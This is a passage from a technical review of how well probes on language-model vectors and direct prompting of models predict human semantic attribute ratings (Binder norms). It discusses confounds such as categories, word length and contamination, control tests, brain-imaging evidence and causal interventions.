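| Regression, FastText | 1.22 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| Regression, BERT for that language | 1.05 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.43 |
| Regression, multilingual BERT | 1.37 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.43 |
| Prompting, GPT-4o | 1.06 | 0.69 | 2.14 | 0.47 |
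| Prompting, Qwen 2.5 7B | 2.38 | 0.50 | 1.45 | 0.41 |
| Prompting, Llama 3.1 8B | 3.93 | 0.38 | 3.68 | 0.24 |

In English, GPT-4o had almost the same error as the BERT regression and a better correlation, although its prompt included only two examples per attribute and the regression was trained on about 428 rated words. But GPT-4o is a much more capable model than BERT, and Peng and colleagues didn't use both methods on any one model, so this doesn't show that prompting is the better method. Their regression could probably have done better, since they took the vectors from BERT's last layer and from random sentences, and other studies got better results with other choices.

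On the Chinese ratings, GPT-4o had the best correlation in the table, but its error was almost three times that of a regression from random vectors. Random vectors can't systematically beat predicting the mean, so the Chinese ratings must have an average variance of at most about 0.73, a third of the corresponding limit for English. With so little variation, a model that uses the scale slightly differently from the raters gets a large error even if it orders the words well. The low variance also explains why multilingual BERT's error of 0.65 in Chinese is much lower than any of the English errors but hardly better than the error from random vectors.

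GPT-4o's lead in Chinese is also doubtful. Qiu and colleagues used ridge regression to predict the 2023 ratings from FastText vectors and got an attribute-wise correlation of 0.49, slightly higher than GPT-4o's 0.47, though they used more attributes and fewer raters.

The Chinese means may vary less because the raters agreed less. The average correlation between raters' profiles for the same word was only 0.19, and averaging conflicting answers pulls the means towards the middle. Doubling the number of raters barely changed the attribute-wise correlation with the English ratings (0.596, compared with 0.59 for the first version), so having only 15 raters can't have been the main reason for the gap between the languages. The correlation was above 0.75 for attributes such as Shape, Colour and Social, but close to zero for Away and Surprised.

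A regression has an advantage in scale only when its training ratings resemble the ones it has to predict. Peng and colleagues trained a regression on Chinese words and ratings with multilingual BERT, then applied it to English. Its correlation was 0.35, so some of the ordering carried over, but its squared error was 3.77, far worse than predicting the English average.

### Sensory and motor ratings

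Prompting studies have also found that models' answers differ more from people's on the senses and actions than on other attributes. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two Google models, PaLM and Gemini, to rate about 4,400 words using the questions from the Lancaster and Glasgow norms. The Glasgow norms cover attributes such as pleasantness, arousal and concreteness. The models at first responded that they had no body and couldn't experience anything, so the researchers asked how much "human beings" experience each thing.

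Xu and colleagues compared how well each model agreed with individual people to how well two people agreed with each other. The model was not reliably worse in 16 of 28 comparisons for the Glasgow attributes, 4 of 24 for the senses and 2 of 20 for actions. All six of the comparisons for senses and actions in which the model was not reliably worse involved GPT-4.

GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mostly for attributes related to vision, and Gemini's improvement on PaLM showed the same pattern more weakly. Xu and colleagues attribute this to training on images. The evidence is suggestive at best, because the newer models also differ in other ways that the companies have not disclosed.

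The comparison between kinds of attribute has a similar weakness, because all the sensory and motor ratings came from one set of norms and all the others from another, with different raters, scales and instructions. Comparing models with human agreement in each set helps, but doesn't remove every difference. Agreement between people also varies within a set. In Trott and Bergen's data, individual raters' scores correlated with the others' at about 0.64 on average for the senses but only 0.47 for actions, and GPT-4 also did worse on actions.

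Xu and colleagues' results may be consistent with those from probes, even though probes predict many of Binder's sensory attributes well from text-only models. A probe can pick out information that a model doesn't use when it answers. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) found something similar for abstract concepts. When 21 models listed properties of these concepts, their lists differed consistently from people's in how far they drew on experience. Yet the paper also found features inside Gemma models that relate to the senses, inner states and social life. A poor answer is therefore weak evidence that the information is missing from the vectors.

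### Whether the models have seen the ratings

Binder's ratings have been free to download for years, so a language model may have been trained on them and could repeat some of the numbers rather than work them out from what it learned about the words. *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025) recommends searching the training data for the ratings if the model is fully open, and otherwise using ratings published after the model's training data ends, although outsiders can't verify that date.

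*Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) found that 21 models could recall questions from four well-known psychological questionnaires, score them and adjust their answers to reach a given score. Those questionnaires are short and widely reproduced, whereas the Binder table has more than 34,000 numbers and probably appears in far fewer places, so a model is less likely to have memorized it.

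Several of Kolling and colleagues' results suggest that their four models were not simply repeating the table. The models' ratings had an RMSE of about 1 point, whereas repeated numbers would have had no error. The models also did much worse when the prompt gave only the attribute's name, which is how the table labels its columns. Their ratings also differed between the two kinds of sentence, which would not happen if they only repeated stored numbers. These results don't rule out partial memory, and they don't apply to larger models.

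Peng and colleagues argue that contamination of GPT-4o's Chinese results is very unlikely because the first Chinese ratings came out after its training data ended. The timing is less clear, since the conference paper on those ratings is from June 2023 and OpenAI gives GPT-4o's cutoff as October 2023. However, the mean ratings from at least 30 raters appeared only in 2025, a year after the researchers had queried the model. If GPT-4o had memorized the English ratings, it could still have used them for the translated words.

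GPT-4o's correlation fell from 0.69 in English to 0.47 in Chinese, probably because the Chinese ratings are harder to predict rather than because GPT-4o had memorised the English ones. The best regression's correlation fell almost as much, from 0.62 to 0.43, and BERT is very unlikely to have learned the ratings from its training text.

Contamination could also affect probes. If a model had learned the ratings during training, its vectors might contain information about them, and holding words out of the regression would not remove it. This is one reason *Chinese sensorimotor and embodiment norms for 3,000 lexicalized concepts* used static vectors. Static vectors trained before Binder and colleagues published their ratings in 2016 can't contain them.

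Kolling and colleagues' new ratings would allow a sharper test of whether a model has memorised Binder's. The two sets of means often differ for the same pair, and no model released before the new ratings could have been trained on them. If a model's answers for the pairs that differ were closer to Binder's means than a third group of human raters' answers were, the model would probably have memorised Binder's means.

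## Other explanations of a low error and the tests for them

A probe can predict an attribute's ratings well even if the model's vectors contain nothing specific to that attribute, because the vectors may contain other information that correlates with it. A thing's category and its ratings on related attributes often correlate with the attribute in this way. Researchers can test most of these alternative explanations with the published ratings, and several existing results are relevant to them.

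### Predicting ratings from categories alone

A vector that only separated foods from tools would be enough to predict some attributes closely. In this example with invented ratings, the prediction for each word is simply the average of its category:

| Word | Category | Taste | Predicted Taste | Pleasant | Predicted Pleasant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| honey | food | 5.6 | 5.0 | 5.2 | 4.2 |
| mustard | food | 5.0 | 5.0 | 3.0 | 4.2 |
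| bread | food | 4.4 | 5.0 | 4.4 | 4.2 |
| spoon | tool | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| hammer | tool | 0.0 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| saw | tool | 0.0 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 2.2 |

For Taste, the RMSE is 0.40 and R² is 0.97, even though honey, mustard and bread all get the same prediction. For Pleasant, the RMSE is 0.77 and R² is 0.63. These figures overstate the method's accuracy, because each average includes the rating of the word being predicted. A Taste probe with an RMSE of 0.40 on these words would not be evidence that the vectors contain any information about taste. BERT's reported R² of 0.93 for Taste, from the later study by Turton's group, could likewise come mostly from recognising foods and drinks.

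The two attributes differ in how much of their variance lies between the categories:

total variance = variance between category averages + variance within categories

In the example, the total variance splits into between-category and within-category parts as 5.92 = 5.76 + 0.16 for Taste and 1.59 = 1.00 + 0.59 for Pleasant. The within-category R² is 1 minus the ratio of a probe's mean squared error to the within-category variance. It is zero for a predictor that gives each word the mean rating of its category. Rater noise limits it more than it limits the ordinary R², because there is less variance to predict. With noise of 0.28 points, even a perfect probe could reach only about 0.51 for Taste and 0.87 for Pleasant.

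A researcher would get the category baseline for real data by fitting the same kind of regression with category labels in place of the vectors. Oneata and colleagues don't report this baseline for the 155 photographed objects, so we can't tell whether Gemma's RMSE of 0.67 is much lower than the labels alone would give.

### Identifying individual words

One published result suggests that the vectors hold more than broad categories. Using BERT's vectors, Chersoni and colleagues identified the right word from its predicted ratings 30% of the time. A predictor given only each word's category would produce the same ratings for every word in that category. Those ratings would always be closest to the same word's actual ratings, so the method could identify at most one word per category.

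A predictor that used only the 28 groups from Binder and colleagues' clustering could identify at most 28 of the 534 words, or 5%. It could place the right word among the ten closest for at most 280 words, or 52%, compared with 76% for BERT. To identify 30% of the words, it would need at least 160 categories, with about three words in each.

This doesn't rule out that the probe uses categories in a subtler way. A vector could encode how typical something is of foods or tools, and the predictions would then vary within each category. The comparison also uses all 65 attributes at once, so it can't show which of them the probe predicts from something other than the category. For example, the probe's predictions for Pleasant could distinguish honey from mustard even if its predictions for Taste depended only on both being foods.

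### How far success follows category boundaries

Oneata and colleagues checked for the category problem in their data on listed properties, which they built from the McRae norms. For each property, they calculated the largest share of its concepts that belong to a single broad category in THINGS. Everything that "tastes sweet" is a food, for example, so that property's share is 1. The correlation between these shares and the probes' scores ranged from 0.41 to 0.59 across the 16 trained models, so probes tended to do better on properties whose concepts mostly belong to one category.

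The correlation doesn't measure how much of a probe's score comes from categories. Some of the listed properties, such as "is a mammal", are categories themselves, and a good model should predict them well. The untrained image encoder had a correlation of 0.34, so part of the pattern appears even without training the encoder. Better models didn't have consistently higher correlations. Gemma's probes scored far higher than GloVe's, but the correlations were 0.54 for Gemma and 0.56 for GloVe, so the difference between the models isn't simply that Gemma is better at categories.

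Some of the properties that Oneata and colleagues single out cut across categories. Gemma's probe scored 51.0 for "is dangerous" and 49.7 for "made of wood", close to its average of 49.8 over all 278 properties but well below its 71.8 for "tastes sweet". They also cite a 2018 study by Pia Sommerauer and Antske Fokkens, who found that static vectors reliably encode danger. That finding is still open to doubt, because a probe could find most dangerous things by recognising weapons and large predators. The study's title gives harder cases, in which tigers are dangerous but zebras are not, and firearms are dangerous but kitchen knives supposedly are not.

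The range of 0.41 to 0.59 doesn't apply to the Binder ratings because they are numeric, not yes-or-no labels. An equivalent check would correlate the share of each attribute's variance that lies between categories with the probe's R², across attributes.

### Shuffling ratings within categories

A more direct test is to shuffle the ratings within each category, among the foods, then among the tools, and so on, and fit the same probe to the shuffled ratings. Honey's Taste rating might move to bread, for example, and bread's to mustard. This keeps each category's average but breaks the link between individual words and their ratings. The probe will do as well as before if it only recognises foods, and worse if it used information about individual foods.

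*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies this idea to another problem. Its probes predict whether transplanting a vector from a language model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed. Vectors from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. To test for this, one control shuffles the real outcomes among vectors at the same position. A probe's score is the chance that it ranks a random success above a random failure, which is 0.5 for guessing. All 50 main probes scored higher on the real outcomes than on the shuffled ones. The average gains were large, at 0.28 on vectors from Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 on those from Qwen 2.5 7B.

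A second control in that work gives every vector at a position the same random label, so a probe can learn the labels only by detecting position. The equivalent for the Binder ratings would be to give every word in a category the same random number. A low error on these numbers would show that categories are easy to recognise from the vectors, which would make the category explanation more plausible.

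The result of shuffling ratings within categories depends on how fine the categories are. Shuffling among all concrete objects would mix foods with tools, and the error would rise even if the probe recognised nothing more specific than food. Shuffling within very small groups changes the error little, because many words keep a rating close to their own. *Evaluating Word Embeddings with Categorical Modularity* (2021) labels 500 words, 442 of them from Binder's set, at three levels of detail. The broadest level has eight categories, such as concrete objects and abstract actions. Running the test at each level would show roughly how specific the probe's information is.

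### Leaving out a whole category

The shuffling test still lets the probe learn from other members of the same category. A stricter test is to hold out a whole category, such as every vehicle, every food or every instrument. Utsumi, Chersoni et al., Turton et al., Herasimchyk et al. and Oneata et al. either left out one word at a time or split the words without regard to category, so their main scores don't measure how well the probe predicts ratings for a category left out of training.

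For Taste, a fair version is impossible, because a probe trained without foods and drinks would have hardly any high ratings to learn from.

Loud is a better candidate, because animals, instruments, vehicles and events can all be loud. A researcher could train a probe for Loud on everything except vehicles, then test whether it ranks loud vehicles, such as the rocket and the ambulance, above quiet ones, such as the sailboat and the escalator. Recognising that something is a vehicle wouldn't help with this ranking, so success would mean that what the probe had learned from other things, such as trumpets and thunder, also applied to vehicles.

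Correlation within the held-out category is the more useful score here. A probe trained without vehicles may rate them all a point too low because its training data contained nothing similar, but it can still rank them correctly.

### Nonsense ratings based on word length

Herasimchyk and colleagues questioned the whole approach by showing that a probe could appear to succeed on meaningless numbers. They replaced each Binder rating with the difference between the number of letters in the word and the number in the attribute's name, ignoring the sign. These are the resulting values for three words:

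| Attribute | duck (4 letters) | hammer (6) | agreement (9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sad (3) | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Loud (4) | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Vision (6) | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Attention (9) | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Communication (13) | 9 | 7 | 4 |

They then used partial least squares to predict these values from BERT's input layer. The average rank correlation was 0.71, compared with 0.74 for the real ratings, and the difference was not statistically significant. (Their text gives 0.73 for the nonsense values, but their results list that number as the score for predicting the nonsense values from themselves.)

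Herasimchyk and colleagues think the high correlation probably arises because so many attributes share the same rank. Many do, since 32 of the 62 attributes they used have names of four or five letters, if "Color" has its American spelling. But ties alone can't produce a high correlation, because a predictor with no information would still average a correlation of about zero, however many values were tied.

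### What the regression could have learned

Another possible explanation is that the regression learns the average profile, meaning each attribute's mean value across words. The nonsense values depend heavily on the attribute's name. For example, "Communication" gets a high value for most words because it is long. If the correlation is computed separately for each word, as it appears to be, the regression could get part of its score from this profile without using any information from BERT.

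The profile is unlikely to be enough, however. Suppose a predictor gave every word the row for a six-letter word such as "hammer". Over the 62 attributes, its rank correlation would be 1 for other six-letter words, about 0.67 for words of five or seven letters, about 0.2 for four or eight, and close to zero for nine. The ranking partly reverses as words get longer. For example, Attention is far above Loud for "duck" but far below it for "agreement". Unless nearly all the words had five to seven letters, the average would be well below 0.71.

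The regression therefore probably used some information about word length in BERT's vectors to predict the nonsense values, which are unrelated to meaning. The vectors could contain this information because BERT splits many rarer words into pieces, whose vectors Herasimchyk and colleagues averaged, and rare words tend to be long. If the correlation was attribute-wise instead, the average profile would contribute nothing and the score would depend even more on word length.

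Predicting the nonsense values from themselves gave a correlation of only 0.73, which is also hard to explain because a single number, the word's length, determines its whole row. Breaking ties at random would lower a perfect prediction's correlation by only about 2% to 4%, so something else in the calculation seems to have reduced the score. Their code is public, so readers could look for the cause and add the missing comparisons, which are the score of the average profile and a regression that predicts word length directly.

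### Neighbours and single attributes

Herasimchyk and colleagues distinguished the real ratings from the nonsense values with a second measure, the share of each word's ten nearest neighbours that the predictions preserved. This share was 56% for the real ratings and 30% for the nonsense values. With a small neural network, the shares were 54% and 31%.

The nonsense values still did better than random ratings, which gave 19%. The average profile can't explain this, because it is the same for every word and so doesn't show which words are neighbours. The result also suggests that BERT's vectors carry some information about word length.

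Herasimchyk and colleagues conclude that the regression recovers geometric similarity, or which concepts are close to each other, and not the individual properties behind it. Two animals may be close in both tables because they are both animals, even if the model encodes no particular property they share. This caution is fair for scores averaged over all the attributes. In another experiment, they gave each concept in the McRae norms random categories, so that a raven might be a fruit and a building instead of a bird and an animal. The score fell only from 0.25 to 0.23. Since a concept has about 13 listed properties and only a few are categories, an average over all the properties can hide a failure on those few.

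But the neighbour result doesn't show that the vectors lack information about individual attributes, because a probe that predicted every attribute perfectly would also reproduce every neighbour. To test whether a probe uses such information or only overall similarity, a researcher needs pairs of words that are similar overall but differ on one attribute, such as "ambulance" and "van", which differ in loudness. A method based on overall similarity would give them nearly the same Loud rating. In the GloVe tests by Turton and colleagues, a neural network did better than the nearest-neighbour method (an R² of 0.61 against 0.51). The gap may reflect information about particular attributes, but averaging a few neighbours is also a cruder way to make predictions.

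All the figures from Herasimchyk and colleagues come from one layer of one model released in 2018, and that layer represents words without context. They argue that the limits come from the ratings and the regression methods, so the choice of model shouldn't matter much. That seems right for the method's upper limits but less so for the comparison itself, because a later layer might encode meaning better and word length worse.

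*LLMs Explain't* (Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues, 2026) reports the same Binder figures but states the conclusion more strongly, claiming that shuffled ratings scored nearly as well as real ones in all three of its datasets. For the Binder ratings, however, the shuffled ratings scored 0.30 and the real ones 0.74. Neither paper explains how the Binder ratings were shuffled. If each attribute's ratings were shuffled among the words, the average profile would have been preserved and could account for the 0.30. Chersoni and colleagues got a word-wise correlation of 0.20 from random vectors in much the same way.

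### Reading one attribute off another

The Pleasant and Happy ratings are so strongly correlated that a probe could predict Pleasant quite well from vectors that encoded only happiness. A quick check is to rescale the Happy probe's predictions with a straight line fitted on the training words and use them as predictions for Pleasant. If the Pleasant probe does no better on held-out words, its low error is not evidence that the vectors encode anything about pleasantness beyond happiness.

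The fuller test asks whether a probe can predict what is left of an attribute once the others have had their say. The researcher predicts Pleasant from the other 64 ratings and subtracts:

remainder = actual Pleasant rating − Pleasant rating predicted from the other attributes

A new probe is then trained on the model's vectors to predict the remainder, the part of a word's rating that its other ratings don't predict. For example, if "medicine" had a Pleasant rating of 1.5 and words with similar ratings on everything else averaged 2.3, its remainder would be −0.8. A probe that relied only on information about Happy or Benefit could not predict that remainder.

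*Do language models learn typicality judgments from text?* (2021) removes unwanted influences in a similar way. It tests whether language models more readily extend a new fact from an item to its whole category when the item is typical. Models also tend to repeat phrases they have just seen, which could produce the same result. The study therefore used a regression to predict the models' scores from the unwanted influences, then correlated the residuals with typicality. The correlations were still 0.27 to 0.45.

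With the Binder ratings, the first regression can easily remove too much. With 64 attributes and only 124 training words, ordinary least squares will fit about half of any noise in the Pleasant ratings. The remainders for the training words will then be too small and won't resemble those for the held-out words. Ridge regression and using the full list of words both reduce the problem. The researcher should also calculate each training word's remainder with a regression fitted to other words.

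Rater noise is a harder problem. Suppose the Pleasant ratings have an SD of 1.4, and the other attributes explain 90% of their variance. The remainder has a variance of 0.196, of which rater noise with an SD of 0.28 points contributes 0.078, so a probe predicting the remainder can reach an R² of at most about 0.60. If the other attributes explain 95%, the limit falls to 0.20. A probe could then fail the test because most of the remainder is noise.

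Even with better data, a failure would still be ambiguous. Feeling happy may be part of what people mean when they call something pleasant, so subtracting Happy may remove some of the meaning of Pleasant along with the overlap. Subtracting only a specific rival explanation is often more informative. For example, to test whether a probe for Loud just detects music, one would subtract only what Music predicts. The same method works for influences outside the ratings, such as word length and frequency.

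### Random ratings and the capacity of the probe

A flexible enough probe might learn the ratings itself, using the vectors only to tell the words apart. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They trained probes to identify the part of speech of words in sentences, using vectors from ELMo. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. Because the labels are random, a probe can learn them only by memorising each word's label.

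They call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity:

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large network was barely more accurate than the linear probe on the real task but memorised far more. Ranking vectors by selectivity could also give a different order from ranking them by accuracy. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The probe may have done well on the first layer partly because that layer made individual words easier to identify.

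Hewitt and Liang's control task can't be applied directly to the Binder ratings. Most words in their test sentences had also appeared in training, so a probe could do well by memorising the words' labels. Binder probes are tested on words that weren't in the training data, and memorising a random rating for "duck" doesn't help predict the one for "thunder". *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) makes the related criticism that the best a model can do on a control task is to memorise the known words and guess the most frequent label for new ones. In a regression, the corresponding guess is the attribute's mean.

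Testing on held-out words rules out memorisation as the cause of a low error, provided no word has vectors in both the training and the test set. Herasimchyk and colleagues found a correlation of 0.01 for random ratings, which is consistent with this.

Shuffling the real ratings among all the words is still useful because it shows how much fitting noise raises a probe's error. Shuffling preserves the ratings' mean, spread and skew. The probe should use the penalty chosen for the real ratings, as in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, because a penalty tuned on shuffled ratings would shrink the weights to almost nothing.

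It is better to report the errors on the real and shuffled ratings side by side than to subtract one from the other, as Hewitt and Liang do with accuracies, because the difference would be misleading here. For example, two sets of vectors, one with 300 coordinates and the other with 1,024, might both give an RMSE of 0.70 on the real ratings of an attribute with an SD of 1. By the formula for uncorrelated coordinates, a least-squares probe trained on 124 words with shuffled ratings would have an RMSE of about 1.31 with the shorter vectors and 1.07 with the longer ones. The differences would be 0.61 and 0.37, so the shorter vectors would appear more selective only because the probe overfits them more.

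High selectivity on the Binder ratings is not enough to show that the vectors encode the rated property, although *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, treats it as a sign that they do. A probe that detected foods would predict the real Taste ratings well and random ones not at all, so it would pass the control without any information about taste.

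A poor result on a control task can also mislead. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that a new kind of probe reached 74.48% on random part-of-speech labels, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on the real ones. This gap, called selectivity, was the smallest of any probe in the comparison, although another test had suggested the opposite ranking. The paper's explanation is that the vectors may contain information that helps with the control task, so high accuracy on it doesn't always come from the probe itself. The nonsense ratings based on word length may be a similar case.

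*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes an alternative measure, the number of bits needed to transmit the correct labels to someone who already has the vectors. The number is low when a probe can learn the labels from few examples. A simple version for the Binder ratings would be to train each probe on 50, 100, 200 and 400 words and compare how fast the error falls. Two models with the same final error could differ in how many rated words their probes needed to reach it.

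### Results that would rule out each explanation

Each result in the right-hand column would show that the alternative does not fully explain a low error, though the alternative might still explain part of it.

| Alternative explanation | Test | Result that would rule it out |
|---|---|---|
| The probe recognises broad categories | Predict the ratings from category labels, and shuffle the ratings within categories | The probe beats the labels on held-out words and does better on real ratings than on shuffled ones |
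| The probe relies on other members of the same category | Hold out the whole category | The probe still orders the words within that category correctly |
| The predictions only repeat the average profile | Score each attribute separately across words | R² on held-out words is clearly above zero |
| The vectors reveal a word's length or frequency | Subtract what length and frequency predict | The probe predicts the remainder |
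| The probe reads the attribute off a related one | Subtract what the related attribute predicts | The probe predicts the remainder |
| The vectors encode only overall similarity | Compare similar words that differ on one attribute | The probe predicts the difference better than a nearest-neighbour method does |
| The probe memorises the ratings | Test on held-out words, and repeat with shuffled ratings | The error is below the mean baseline for real ratings but not for shuffled ones |

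## From a low error to a grasp of word meaning

Concluding from a low error that a model grasps what words mean takes four steps:

1. The Binder ratings capture part of what words mean.
2. The model's vectors carry the information that the ratings express.
3. The model uses this information when it produces its output.
4. Using it amounts to grasping the meaning.

A low error is direct evidence only that the vectors carry the information needed to predict the ratings. Research in brain imaging and psychology is needed to judge whether the ratings capture meaning, and experiments on the model itself are needed to find out whether it uses the information. Whether using it would amount to grasping a word's meaning is partly a philosophical dispute.

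### Predicting brain activity from the ratings

Binder and colleagues chose the attributes to match brain systems, so one test is whether the ratings predict brain activity. Anderson, Binder and colleagues tried this in *Predicting Neural Activity Patterns Associated with Sentences Using a Neurobiologically Motivated Model* (2016). Fourteen people read 240 short sentences in an fMRI scanner, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood flow. The researchers estimated an activity pattern for each word from the sentences that contained it, then fitted a regression from the 65 ratings to these patterns. To predict the pattern for a new sentence, they averaged the predictions for its words. In a region of the left temporal lobe, the predictions were better than chance for 11 of the 14 people. But averaging ignores word order, so the method would predict the same activity for "the dog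 bit the man" and "the man bit the dog".

Word vectors learned from text also predict brain activity, and in one early comparison several kinds did so better than the Binder ratings. Abnar, Ahmed and colleagues (2017), in *Experiential, Distributional and Dependency-based Word Embeddings have Complementary Roles*, used scans of nine people who saw 60 nouns with drawings. They trained a regression on all but two of the nouns and tested whether it could tell the remaining two apart. However, only about half the nouns had Binder ratings, and the ranking of the methods varied from person to person. In one person's data, the ratings led to more confusion among body parts and insects than the best text vectors did.

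The kind of word may matter too. *Experientially-grounded and distributional semantic vectors* is one of several studies that compare text-based models with models built from sensory, motor and emotional information.

This study found that both kinds of model matched brain activity for action words, but in two regions of the left hemisphere only the models that included experience matched the activity for object words.

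The ratings have shown a clearer advantage with larger sets of nouns. Fernandino and Conant (2023), in *The Primacy of Experience in Language Processing*, describe an earlier fMRI study that tested whether words with similar ratings also evoke similar brain activity. A 48-attribute version of the ratings explained all the variance that Word2Vec or GloVe vectors did, plus another 17% of the explainable variance.

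### Reaction times

Fernandino and Conant's own experiment used priming, in which people recognise a word faster just after seeing a related one. In each trial, the 31 participants saw a noun for 150 milliseconds, then decided whether the next string of letters was a word. Each of 210 target nouns appeared in two sessions about a week apart, after a different noun each time. The difference in reaction time showed which of the two nouns had helped more.

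The researchers predicted these differences from the 48 attributes, from five kinds of static text vector and from three models based on categories. The attributes did best. Their predictions had a correlation of 0.52 with the average effect, explaining 27% of its variance. The attributes still predicted priming when the researchers controlled for any one of the other models. None of the text or category models reliably predicted priming once the attributes were controlled for.

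One objection is that the attributes had an unfair advantage, because people had made explicit judgments about the words. Fernandino and Conant therefore built a control model from 12 other rated features that, in their view, don't clearly correspond to major brain systems. It predicted priming less well, so the use of ratings alone doesn't explain the attributes' performance. But seven of the 12 features, including Number, Path, Dark and Happy, have the same names as Binder attributes, and others, such as "Musicality", look like renamed ones. Fernandino and Conant had helped choose the 65 attributes for their basis in the brain, but later treated around a dozen of them as lacking a clear one. An error averaged over all 65 therefore combines attributes with strong and weak support.

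These results are good evidence that the ratings capture something about meaning that categories and static text vectors miss, but they don't extend to transformers. Kolling and colleagues had language models rate words on Binder's attributes in the context of stories that seven people listened to in a scanner. These ratings predicted brain activity better than ratings of the same words in isolation or context-free vectors from Llama 2 7B, but contextual vectors from the same Llama model predicted it better still.

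### Verbal judgments, not brain data

The Binder ratings contain no brain measurements. Even in the sentence study by Anderson and colleagues, one group of people rated the words and another group was scanned. A probe with a low error therefore predicts what people report about words.

It is tempting to reason that if the vectors predict the ratings and the ratings predict brain activity, the vectors must predict brain activity too. This doesn't follow. If a probe's predictions have a correlation of a with the ratings, and the ratings have a correlation of b with some measure of brain activity, then the correlation between the predictions and the brain measure can lie anywhere in the range

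ab ± √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

With a = 0.7 and b = 0.5, the range is −0.27 to 0.97, so researchers have to measure the link between a model and the brain directly.

Even a model that predicts brain activity directly may not process language as the brain does. *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (2024) reports that sentence length, a sentence's position in the text and static word vectors together account for most of the success of GPT2-XL, a 2019 language model, in predicting fMRI data.

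### What the vectors carry

The control tests partly support the claim that the vectors carry the information in the ratings. Probes' predicted ratings are often enough to identify individual words, so the vectors contain more than broad categories. But for most individual attributes, nobody has shown that a probe uses information about the attribute itself rather than something correlated with it.

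Concreteness is a rival explanation that applies across categories. *The Representational Alignment between Humans and Language Models* (2025) tested how far it explains people's judgments of word similarity in an odd-one-out task. After controlling for word frequency, length and spelling, the correlation between people's similarity judgments and similarity in concreteness was 0.53. The corresponding correlation was between 0.17 and 0.30 for four of the five language models tested, and 0.06 for GPT-2. Since most of the Binder attributes distinguish abstract from concrete things, a probe could reduce its error considerably on the full word list by using concreteness. This would help much less on the 155 photographed objects, which are all concrete.

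Brain data offer a different way to compare the vectors with the ratings. Kolling and Toneva (2026), in *Decomposing Brain-LLM Alignment with Interpretable Semantic Representations*, predicted the brain activity of the seven story listeners from Llama 2 7B's vectors, from the language models' ratings on Binder's attributes, and from both together. If r² is the share of variance that each version predicts, the part that the vectors and ratings have in common is

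shared = r²(vectors) + r²(ratings) − r²(both)

Across the whole brain, the vectors explained 0.039 of the variance, the ratings explained 0.028, and the two together explained 0.039. The shared part was 0.028, or 71% of what the vectors explained and 98% of what the ratings explained. So nearly everything in the ratings that helped predict brain activity was also in the vectors.

This supports the idea that the vectors carry the information, but only for the ratings as a whole. Removing Number, the attribute with the largest effect, cut the shared part by only about 3%, because related attributes contain much of the same information. Removing the top 20 attributes cut it by 27%. The overlap could also come partly from how many words the speaker said during each scan, since the researchers added up the scores of all the words in that time. Two of the four models that supplied the ratings also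 belong to the Llama family, which may have increased the overlap.

### Information that is present but unused

A probe can find information that the model doesn't use. For example, the vector for "trumpet" might encode loudness as a by-product of training, without this affecting any later calculation. Language models give ratings that correlate with people's when asked directly, so some information about the attributes must affect their answers, but it might not come from the part of the vector that the probe uses.

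To find out, researchers can change the vector and watch the output. If a linear probe predicts a rating ŷ from the vector x with weights w, the smallest change that moves the prediction to a chosen value y* is

x′ = x + (y* − ŷ) w / ‖w‖²

where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. Suppose the weights for Loud are (3, 4) and the predicted rating for "sailboat" is 2. Raising it to 5 means adding 3 × (3, 4)/25 = (0.36, 0.48) to the vector.

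The probe will now predict 5, but this is no evidence of anything, because the formula guarantees it. What counts is what the model does next with the altered vector. If the model uses this information, it should become more likely to continue a story with the sailboat waking the neighbours, or to answer that a sailboat is louder than a bicycle. A convincing test would show that:

- larger changes to the rating have larger effects on answers about loudness;
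- answers about unrelated matters, such as the boat's colour, hardly change;
- an equally large change in a random direction doesn't have the same effect;
- removing the information makes answers about loudness worse.

*Steering the Language Axis* (2026) applies such interventions to a different property, the language in which a model writes. To remove the information, it sets the vector's component along the relevant direction to the average and leaves the rest unchanged. As a control, it makes a change of the same size in a random direction. Because the vectors have 2,048 coordinates, a random direction is almost perpendicular to the one under study, with a typical cosine of about 0.02. If the random change had the same effect, the cause would be disturbing the vector in general, not the property itself.

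### Changing a graded property

Ratings are a matter of degree, which allows a more demanding test. In *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026) studied how strongly verbs favour one of two sentence patterns, as in "gave her a book" and "gave a book to her". People and language models both tend to repeat a pattern they have just encountered. The researchers extracted vectors from example sentences and added them to Llama 2 13B as it processed a new sentence. This made the model favour the same pattern, to a degree that depended on the verb in the examples.

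They then used regression to find the direction that encoded the verbs' preferences, and edited it. When they reversed each preference, replacing a value b between 0 and 1 with 1 − b, the relationship between the verbs and the model's output reversed too. When they gave all the verbs the same extreme value, the differences between verbs disappeared.

The same experiment would work for Loud. Replacing each word's rating r with 6 − r should reverse the model's ranking of things by loudness, and setting every rating to 6 should eliminate the ranking.

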